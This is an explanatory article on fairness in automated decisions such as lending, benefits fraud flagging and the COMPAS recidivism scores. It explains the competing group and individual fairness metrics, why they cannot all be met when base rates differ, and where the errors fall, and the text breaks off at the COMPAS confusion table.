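# Fairness and non-discrimination in automated decisions: how they are measured, why the metrics conflict, and who bears the errors

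## How an automated decision is made and where groups can be treated differently

Banks, employers, hospitals, welfare offices and police forces use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, hire, treat, investigate or search. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such systems serve some groups worse than others, how to measure the difference, and what to do about it. The subject draws on statistics, law and moral philosophy, and the same words often have different meanings in these fields. Groups can be treated differently at almost any stage of a decision, and a loan application illustrates most of these stages.

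### From application to decision

A lender wants creditworthy borrowers, but no database has a column for creditworthiness. Someone at the lender therefore picks a recorded outcome to stand in for it, such as whether past borrowers defaulted. This outcome is the label, which the model will predict. The choice is easy to overlook. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise with 37 graduate students who had all studied machine learning. The team that picked finance described its prediction task as assessing creditworthiness, which leaves the label undefined.

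Groups can be treated differently here if the label measures the real quantity more accurately for one group than for another, or if the label is itself a past human decision. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest that the company had designed one model at least partly to replicate its own earlier decisions on applicants for a different product. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the investigation.

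Next the lender gathers records of past loans. These show repayment only for people who got a loan, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this as the problem of selective labels. If earlier loan officers turned away most applicants from one group, the records contain little information on how its members repay, and the model has to extrapolate. Measurement errors can also affect some groups more than others. Immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so a credit history that counts only bank loans understates how reliably their members have repaid.

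A training algorithm then searches for the rule that best links what the lender knew about each past borrower (income, debts, length of credit history) to the label. The rule may be a scorecard that adds up points or a machine-learning model that combines many variables. Banks that took part in workshops with ECB Banking Supervision (2025) used well-established machine-learning techniques alongside traditional models for credit scoring, and none reported using generative AI for it. A single rule for everyone works poorly when the same fact means different things in different groups. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this aggregation bias and gives an example from medicine, where men and women with similar underlying conditions can show different symptoms.

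For each new applicant, the model produces a score, say a 7 per cent risk of default. That score can be right on average for one group and too high for another. The lender refuses everyone whose score is above a threshold it sets, such as 10 per cent. A group with a larger share of members above the threshold will have a higher refusal rate even if every score is accurate, and the gap between groups will change if the lender moves the threshold to 8 or 12 per cent.

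In the last step, a rule or a person makes the decision, with or without the score. Until June 2023, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest automatically declined anyone without at least a green card before assessing their ability to repay. Until 2018, its underwriters could also depart from the model's recommendation, with no written policy on when to do so. For example, an underwriter could offer an applicant with a job at a top law firm better terms than the score warranted.

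Legislators often rely on human reviewers to catch discriminatory models, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly for that purpose. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from one of two models. One model used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans; the other, "fair" model lacked both variables. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the discriminatory one might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both models equally often. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias,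 because participants overrode its recommendations to suit their own preferences. This was an online experiment with small payments, and bank lending staff may behave differently at work, but the result gives little reason to treat human review as a sufficient check.

### The confusion matrix and the base rate

A table called the confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes of a yes-or-no prediction. In the loan example, "positive" means the model predicts default, so a positive result is a burden on the applicant because the lender refuses the loan. A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default.

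| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts default, lender refuses | 60 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Model predicts repayment, lender approves | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

The 90 false positives are applicants who were refused a loan they would have repaid, and the 40 false negatives are applicants who got a loan and cost the lender money. The matrix counts every error in a cell equally, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing someone a loan for education affects their life very differently from refusing them a loan of similar size for a holiday home.

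The share of a group that truly has the predicted outcome is its base rate, here 10 per cent. Suppose a second group of 1,000 has a base rate of 20 per cent, and in both groups the model catches 60 per cent of those who would default and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who would repay. The lender then refuses 150 people in the first group and 200 in the second, so the refusal rates differ even though the error rates are the same. Much of the dispute over fairness metrics, the numbers used to compare how a system treats different groups, starts here.

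A real lender cannot fill in the top row of the table, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. The default rate it records for a group covers only the people it approved, so the rate depends partly on whom it chose to approve.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic fails

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. In American lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The characteristics protected by Britain's Equality Act 2010 include disability, pregnancy, gender reassignment and sexual orientation. A gap may appear only for people with a particular combination of characteristics. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits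 by Black women, who could not prove sex discrimination because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination because Black men had not.

The obvious precaution is to withhold the characteristic from the model, and American lenders do this to comply with the law. But other variables carry the same information. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, separates simple proxies, single variables linked to the characteristic, from complex ones, sets of variables that reveal it together. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

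odds of membership given a value = (how many times more common the value is inside the group than outside) × (odds of membership beforehand)

Suppose a group makes up 3 per cent of applicants, and a certain postcode is five times as common inside the group as outside it. An applicant with that postcode has about a 13 per cent chance of belonging to the group. If the applicant also has an occupation that is five times as common in the group, and occupation is independent of postcode both inside and outside the group, the factors multiply to 25 and the chance rises to about 44 per cent. A model with hundreds of variables can use many such combinations. Sharma argues that screening variables one at a time by their correlation with the group can miss even simple cases. A variable that is one for a few members and zero for everyone else correlates weakly with membership overall, yet a value of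 one identifies a member with certainty.

The practical effect of this is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that other variables in credit data, chiefly age and marital status, predict a borrower's gender with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These predictions are far from reliable, and a model that can predict gender does not necessarily make worse decisions about women.

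In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) simulated defaults for mortgage applicants in a dataset based on real Boston applications. They trained an algorithm on 2,000 applicants, with about fifty variables each, and compared predicted default across white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Most of the gap between groups remained when they removed race, and also removing the ten variables most correlated with race narrowed the gap without closing it. Most of the gap survived the removal of race partly because the simulation gave race no effect of its own on default. The gap came from other traits that differ between the groups, and ignoring race does not change those traits.

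A gap between racial groups can remain after race is removed from a model's inputs, even if the model doesn't infer race from other data. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers gained less from the newer methods. In a VoxEU column, they attribute this mainly to machine learning's greater flexibility in fitting patterns of risk, and less to its ability to infer race from other data. They also found that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups in the earlier decision whether to grant a mortgage.

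Deleting every correlated variable would often remove the best predictors of repayment. Income, credit score and debt all correlate with race, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes, and lenders routinely use all three. Some institutions sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists, according to interviews that Sharma cites, but regulators have given them no numerical cut-off.

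Ignoring group membership can also create disparities. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 loans from a US online platform that approves and prices loans with no human involvement and without using race or gender. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, against 8.3 to 8.8 for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers paid too little for theirs.

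The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables. The substitute overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. When the researchers added race and gender, both errors disappeared. With this change, approvals would have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black applicants. Overall accuracy hardly changed (the AUC went from 0.665 to 0.667), so a lender monitoring only the AUC would have missed both errors. The researchers had to infer race and gender from names and other data, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

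Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, similarly concludes from other lending data that using responsibly collected protected characteristics can reduce discrimination and raise profits. American fair-lending law forbids lenders from using them this way.

### Bias, discrimination and unfairness

Bias, in the narrow sense, is a statistical gap, such as the amount by which a model overestimates women's risk of default. Anyone with the data can compute it. Discrimination is a legal finding that a court or regulator reaches by applying a statute. The statute may forbid treating people differently because of a protected characteristic (direct discrimination) or applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without justification (indirect discrimination). Unfairness is a moral judgement. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness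 in Practice*, centre it on the duty to treat others as moral equals, though they acknowledge that the word has dozens of meanings in English and is notoriously hard to translate.

Any of the three can occur without the others. American courts accept differences in creditworthiness as a justification for unequal lending outcomes, so a gap in approval rates may be lawful. Earnest was accused of discrimination and paid to settle the case without admitting the allegations, so there was no finding. A model could predict default without error for every group while relying on incomes that reflect past discrimination in the labour market. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "societal bias" for data that accurately record an objectionable state of affairs, and better measurement does not remove it. For the women in the audit by Coots and colleagues, the gap is measurable and many people would call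 it unfair, but the most direct correction would be illegal.

### Origins of the field

Designers of educational and employment tests ran into these problems long before machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought their tests under scrutiny, and *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the formal definitions of fairness that followed. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if a single prediction line was consistently too high or too low for one group, which is close to what the loan audit found for women half a century later. Thorndike objected that fairness depends on how an institution uses the scores, and in 1971 Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict except in special cases. By 1976 the literature contained several of the group metrics now standard in machine learning. Work then largely stopped, with no agreement on which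 definition to prefer, and surged again after 2016. That year, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst) argued that data mining would force a re-examination of what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. The news organisation ProPublica also reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in US courts, mislabelled Black defendants as higher risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Black and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 papers from the new literature, mostly published from 2018 to 2022. About 300 dealt with a particular stage of building a system, and most of those focused on the statistical model, with far fewer on the choice of label or on what happens once the system is in use.

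## What each fairness metric measures

Most group metrics are fractions built from the four cells of the confusion matrix, and they differ mainly in the denominator. In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model to flag claimants who may be overpaid, and investigates each one. "Positive" therefore means a flag for investigation, which is a burden. Groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each, and the base rate of overpayment is 40 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. In both groups the model flags 80 per cent of overpaid claimants (the true positive rate) and 20 per cent of correctly paid ones (the false positive rate).

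| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid and flagged (true positives) | 320 | 160 |
| Overpaid, not flagged (false negatives) | 80 | 40 |
| Correctly paid but flagged (false positives) | 120 | 160 |
| Correctly paid, not flagged (true negatives) | 480 | 640 |

The metrics give different verdicts on these counts:

| Metric | Fraction compared | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | flagged, out of everyone | 44% | 32% |
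| Equal opportunity | flagged, out of the overpaid | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | the same, and also flagged, out of the correctly paid | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | overpaid, out of the flagged | 72.7% | 50% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 12% | 16% |

As in the loan example, the group with the higher base rate is flagged more often, even though the error rates are equal. But members of B, the group with the lower base rate, face more investigations that find nothing.

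In the formulas below, F = 1 means the model flags a claimant, Y = 1 means the claimant is overpaid, and G is the claimant's group. P(F = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the model flags a member of group A.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity compares how likely members of each group are to be investigated, whether or not they are overpaid. It matters to anyone concerned with how a benefit or burden is spread over a population. Outsiders can often calculate it because it requires no record of the true outcome and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, decisions may be more visible to the public than errors. It also suits people who distrust the recorded outcomes. If investigators have checked group A more closely for years, its 40 per cent base rate may partly reflect that extra checking.

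Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a system can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which may happen by accident when there is little training data on the second group. De Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives an example with two groups of four people, each with two qualified and two unqualified members. The classifier gets everyone right in one group and everyone wrong in the other, but it selects half of each group, so demographic parity holds.

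The other objection is that a flawless model can fail the test, as it would in the benefits example by flagging 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. The strength of this objection depends on how accurate the label is, because a model that perfectly predicts a biased record isn't flawless.

### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as the alternative. It compares people who have the same true outcome:

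P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 0, the metric tests whether a correctly paid claimant's group changes their chance of a pointless investigation. A perfect model always passes. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also argues that the metric gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data on groups they predict badly, since a model that works well only for the majority fails.

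Equal opportunity requires the rate of positive predictions to be the same across groups only among people with Y = 1. Hardt and colleagues took Y = 1 to be a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, so people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. In the benefits office, Y = 1 means being overpaid, so equal opportunity guarantees only that the model catches overpaid claimants at the same rate in both groups. It would still hold if the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correctly paid claimants in group A and 40 per cent in group B. Where a positive result is a burden, the same requirement for people with Y = 0, called predictive equality, usually matters more to the people affected. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with defendants whom a court tool wrongly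 rates as likely to reoffend.

Equal overall accuracy is a much weaker condition. Grazioso and colleagues imagine a lender that approves every man and refuses every woman, although half of each group would repay. Its decisions are right half the time for both sexes, so it meets the condition.

### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity starts from the flag and looks at how often it is right:

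P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B)

This fraction is the positive predictive value, and it matters most to whoever acts on the flag. In the example, an investigator finds an overpayment in 73 per cent of visits to members of A and 50 per cent of visits to members of B. Mitchell and colleagues report that the makers of COMPAS defended their tool on this basis, arguing that people should be grouped by the prediction because the decision-maker knows nothing else at the time. The metric also matters to the people flagged. Grazioso and colleagues note that if a hiring tool's invitations are less reliable for one group, recruiters may come to trust that group's candidates less, which introduces a secondary bias into the later interviews.

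Calibration extends the idea from a yes-or-no flag to a score, S:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

A stricter version, calibration within groups, also requires this frequency to equal s, so that a score of 30 per cent means a 30 per cent chance in every group. A reader can then take the score at face value without knowing the person's group. A flexible model trained on enough representative data often produces calibrated scores without any special effort, though the lending audit described earlier found a score that overestimated women's risk.

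Calibration alone offers limited protection. Suppose the benefits office gives everyone in A a score of 40 per cent and everyone in B a score of 20 per cent. Both scores match the real frequencies, so the system is calibrated. But with a threshold of 30 per cent, the office would send an investigator to everyone in A and no one in B.

In the table, equalised odds holds but predictive parity fails. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both; the proof is in the next section.

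### False positive share

The false positive share counts wrongly flagged people as a fraction of the whole group:

P(F = 1 and Y = 0 | G = A) = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The probability that a member of the group goes through a needless investigation is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, for A and 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, for B. This matters to the group as a community and to organisations that represent it. The probability is higher for B because fewer of its members are overpaid, so more of them can be investigated needlessly.

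The denominators are easy to confuse, and a reported percentage of "false positives" is hard to interpret without its denominator. The 120 wrongly flagged members of A are 20 per cent of its correctly paid claimants, 12 per cent of all its claimants and 27 per cent of those flagged (the false discovery rate).

The metrics also differ in the data they require. The office can calculate the false positive share and the positive predictive value from its own case files and a headcount, because both use outcomes only for people it investigated. The true and false positive rates also require outcomes for people it never investigated, so the office would have to check a random sample of them.

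### Difference or ratio

An auditor can compare two groups' rates by subtracting or dividing them, and the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose an employer invites 90 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women to interview. The impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, is 0.89 for women, a seemingly modest gap. But the employer rejects 10 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, so women are twice as likely to be rejected. The difference is 10 percentage points whether the auditor compares invitations or rejections.

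The four-fifths rule in American employment law compares groups' selection rates as a ratio, with a cut-off of 0.8. In the benefits example, the result depends on whether the rule is applied to people who are flagged or people who are not. Group B's flag rate is 0.73 times group A's, which is below the cut-off. The model leaves 56 per cent of A and 68 per cent of B unflagged, a ratio of 0.82, which is above it.

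Differences between rates can also mislead. Flag rates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent are only one percentage point apart, but one group is twice as likely to be flagged. Publishing the rates themselves lets readers calculate either the difference or the ratio.

### Conditional parity

All the group metrics so far use only the decision or score, the true outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious. They proved that two situations can produce exactly the same figures, so that no oblivious test can tell them apart, even though the variables depend on one another differently and one situation may seem fairer than the other. Conditional parity, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness each use something beyond these three inputs.

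Conditional parity compares selection rates among people who share some characteristic R that the auditor accepts as a legitimate reason for different treatment:

P(F = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(F = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every value r

Suppose that in each group the benefits office flags 60 per cent of self-employed claimants and 20 per cent of the others. If 60 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B are self-employed, the overall rates are 44 per cent for A and 32 per cent for B, as in the table. Conditional parity holds, and the whole gap comes from the groups' different rates of self-employment.

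This does not settle whether the gap is justified. Self-employed people's incomes may be harder to report correctly, or members of A may be self-employed because employers refuse to hire them, and the data would look the same in either case. Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on a proxy for the protected characteristic can hide a disparity. The remaining gap tends to shrink as the auditor conditions on more variables. An auditor who conditions on everything except group membership requires only that the system ignore group membership, an approach whose weaknesses the previous section described.

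### Individual fairness

A system can satisfy a group metric and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a rule for pairs of people instead:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y, which is small when they are alike for the purpose at hand. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to x's possible results, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If one claimant has a 30 per cent chance of being flagged and another has a 45 per cent chance, their probabilities are 0.15 apart on the simplest measure. The rule allows this if the distance between the two claimants is at least 0.15.

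The rule uses probabilities because a fixed threshold gives opposite results to claimants who barely differ. One just above the threshold is certain to be flagged, and one just below is certain not to be. Under the rule, the chance of a flag has to rise gradually. Treating everyone identically would also satisfy the rule, so Dwork and colleagues look for the system that best serves the decision-maker's goals while respecting the limit for every pair of claimants. They show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find it.

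The rule tests whether a similar person would have got the same result, which matters to any individual with a complaint. But the test depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are, which no dataset contains. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone decides which similarities count. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply a measure that would be public and open to revision, and called justifying access to it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

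A similarity measure that ignores group membership can still be biased. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a school that recruits for its maths team by looking at students' choice of major. If maths lovers in one group are steered towards economics and those in the other towards engineering, a measure that ignores group will treat the wrong students as similar. If a measure places most of group A far from most of group B, the rule that similar people be treated similarly also permits very different selection rates for the two groups.

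Some researchers ask people whether particular pairs deserve similar treatment instead of writing a formula for similarity. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), which takes a sampling approach, notes that no sample of comparisons can guarantee similar treatment for every similar pair, and offers a weaker guarantee. Another definition, envy-freeness, needs no measure of similarity. It requires that nobody would prefer another person's chances to their own. De Raaij finds this reasonable for online advertisements, where people want different things, but useless for loans, where everyone wants approval and envy-freeness would give all applicants the same chance of it.

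### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with a hypothetical version of themselves. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group:

P(F[G←a] = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(F[G←b] = 1 | X = x, G = a)

F[G←b] is the decision the person would have received if their group had been b, and X is everything else on record about them. Both sides of the equation describe the same person, who actually belongs to group a.

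Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable affects the others. The analyst first infers the person's unrecorded background traits from their record, then changes the person's group in the equations, and finally recalculates everything that depends on group, including the decision.

In one example of counterfactual unfairness, a car insurer charges more for red cars without looking at ethnicity. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one ethnic group like red cars too but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them. The price is counterfactually unfair because the same driver, with a different ethnicity, might have bought a blue car and paid less. If the relationships are linear, the insurer can correct this by adding ethnicity to its model, which separates the preference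 for red cars due to aggression from the preference due to ethnicity.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an "unfairness score", the fraction of people whose prediction would change if their demographic information changed and all other factors stayed fixed. Taken literally, this common shortcut would give the red-car insurer a perfect score of zero, because the insurer never uses ethnicity. Kusner and colleagues instead hold fixed only the factors that group membership does not affect.

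The researchers tested the method on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance test scores. They assumed that race and sex influence all three. One version inferred a hidden trait, "knowledge", that is independent of race and sex. Another subtracted the part of each score that race and sex predict and used the remainder. Both were modestly less accurate than ordinary models. Their typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, against 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. But when the researchers checked the ordinary models for counterfactual unfairness, they assumed that their own causal model was true.

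Data alone cannot supply that assumption, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations are in general unfalsifiable even with experimental data. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) distinguishes the true causal model, which determines whether a system is fair, from the model an analyst has fitted. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Some statisticians doubt that asking what would have happened "had this person been white" is precise enough to have an answer, and prefer questions about a feasible change, such as a different name on a CV. People can also disagree about which effects of race to remove. If race affects education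 and education affects hiring, one employer may accept this indirect effect and another may not.

Researchers also dispute how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) take opposite sides. In the law school case the two definitions are close, because a prediction built only from traits independent of race and sex will have the same distribution in every group. But meeting demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. De Raaij's classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. It meets demographic parity, yet a person who changed groups and kept the same qualifications would get the opposite result.

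### More than two outcomes

Hospitals sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases, and banks offer several tiers of credit. Demographic parity extends easily to such decisions: each group must have the same share of its members in every category. Equalised odds extends too, and requires

P(F = k | Y = j, G = A) = P(F = k | Y = j, G = B), for every true category j and assigned category k

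Equal opportunity does not carry over directly to decisions with more than two outcomes, because there is no longer a single positive outcome. Grazioso and colleagues replace it with two conditions. Diagonal equality requires the system to be right equally often for each group within each true category. A system that recognises 90 per cent of emergencies in one group and 60 per cent in another fails this condition. Off-diagonal equality requires each type of mistake to be equally common across groups within each true category. A bank might wrongly reject 15 per cent of one group's middle-tier borrowers and 45 per cent of another's. The two groups could still have the same total error rate if the bank wrongly upgrades more of the first group to the best tier, so comparing totals alone could miss the harm. If off-diagonal equality holds exactly, so does diagonal equality, because the shares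 of correct and incorrect decisions in each true category add up to one.

Auditors often simplify the problem by testing one category against all the others combined. To measure what this misses, Grazioso and colleagues trained models on two public datasets and compared such tests with their own method, which finds the largest gap between any two groups in any category. In census data, which they divided into three categories of income and education, the largest gap in selection rates between men and women was 32 percentage points. When they tested the low-income, low-education category alone, the gap was 5 points.

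They conclude that these simplified tests are an unreliable basis for audits. For demographic parity this is too strong. Their table shows that the test on one of the other two classes found the full 32 points, so an auditor who runs all three tests and keeps the largest result would miss none of it. Equalised odds is different because a test of "routine" against the rest pools urgent and emergency patients, and can miss a group whose emergencies the system more often treats as routine. The largest understatement, about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from data on university students. That figure comes from comparing the main model with another trained only to predict dropping out, so the change of model may account for part of it.

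### Rankings

A ranking places people relative to one another, so one person can rise only if another falls. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of a university that ranks four men and four women and interviews the top four in order. Sorted by score, the top four are a man, a man, a woman and a man. Proportional representation in the top four requires two women, so the woman in fifth place replaces the man in fourth, and the total score of the interviewees falls from 47 to 45. A stricter rule requires proportional representation at every point down the list, as closely as whole numbers allow. Under this rule, the second man and the first woman also swap places, so the order becomes man, woman, man, woman.

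The order matters because people reading a list pay more attention to the top. Exposure metrics weight each position by the attention it receives and compare the average weight across groups. A common formula divides by the logarithm of the position plus one, so that second place gets 63 per cent as much attention as first place and fourth place gets 43 per cent. Under this formula, women receive 20 per cent of the attention in the original top four, 36 per cent after the first change and 41 per cent after the second. If attention halved with each position instead, women's share after the second change would be 33 per cent. Zehlike and colleagues report that researchers disagree on how to define exposure and on whether a candidate's exposure should depend on merit.

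## Why the metrics cannot all be satisfied at once

In the benefits example, the two groups have equal error rates, but flags are correct 73 per cent of the time in group A and 50 per cent in group B. If the office adjusts the model to make flags equally reliable, some other measure will differ between the groups. This follows from arithmetic, so it also happens when a caseworker selects claimants by hand.

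### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value. The model flags N × p × TPR people correctly and N × (1 − p) × FPR people wrongly. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for FPR gives an identity published by Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

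FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the office wants flags in both groups to be right 72.7 per cent of the time, and still wants to catch 80 per cent of overpaid claimants. The middle factor is then 0.375 for everyone, and only the first factor differs:

Group A: 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 20 per cent

Group B: 0.25 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 7.5 per cent

B's false positive rate has to fall from 20 to 7.5 per cent. The office would need a more accurate model for B to achieve this, because a stricter threshold alone would also miss more overpaid claimants. With such a model, correctly paid members of A would be 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation as correctly paid members of B.

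Chouldechova points out that a designer can choose which of the three equalities to give up. For the benefits office, the choices look like this:

| Equality given up | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | PPV, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 72.7% and 50% |
| False positive rate | 80% and 80% | 20% and 7.5% | 72.7% and 72.7% |
| True positive rate | 30% and 80% | 7.5% and 7.5% | 72.7% and 72.7% |

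The last row protects correctly paid claimants equally, but the office would miss 70 per cent of the overpayments in group A.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first factor in the identity is then the same in both groups. It also disappears if the model never flags anyone wrongly, because PPV is then 100 per cent and FPR is zero whatever the base rates are.

### The theorem on calibrated scores

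Many systems give a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, combined calibration within groups, under which scores match real frequencies in every group, with two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
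- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions are the version of equalised odds that applies to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

A short argument shows why. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to

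x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If overpaid claimants average a score of 70 per cent in both groups, correctly paid ones must average 20 per cent in A and 7.5 per cent in B. Both averages can match across the groups only if the same share of claimants is overpaid in each, or if prediction is perfect, with every overpaid claimant scoring 100 per cent and every correctly paid one scoring 0.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions, but do not guarantee it. The simplest way is to give everyone the same score, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge is not very informative. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so replacing an algorithm with a person does not remove the conflict.

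### Demographic parity against equalised odds

A similar conflict affects demographic parity. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If equalised odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

gap in selection rates = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR)

In the benefits example this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points, which is the gap between the flag rates of 44 and 32 per cent. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A model whose TPR equals its FPR flags overpaid and correctly paid claimants at the same rate, so it is no better than selecting claimants at random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves this result and shows that the conflict grows as the model becomes more useful.

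Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review, so being preselected benefits the applicant. A third of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of young workers. If the bank preselects 70 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not in each group, it preselects 43 per cent of experienced workers and 34 per cent of young ones. It could instead preselect 30 per cent of each group and still include 70 per cent of those who would repay, but it would then preselect 10 per cent of the experienced workers who would not repay and 26 per cent of the young ones who would not.

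The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for assessing profiling that compares the make-up of the people selected for investigation with that of the population. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, show that this amounts to demographic parity, and recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on it. That advice is hard to follow where it matters most, because agencies often use demographic parity precisely because they lack the reliable record of true outcomes needed to compare base rates.

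### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between metrics concerns COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. It uses a questionnaire and other information to score defendants from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and they treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". A positive is therefore a higher-risk rating, which is a burden. For the defendants with two years of records, the results were:

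| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
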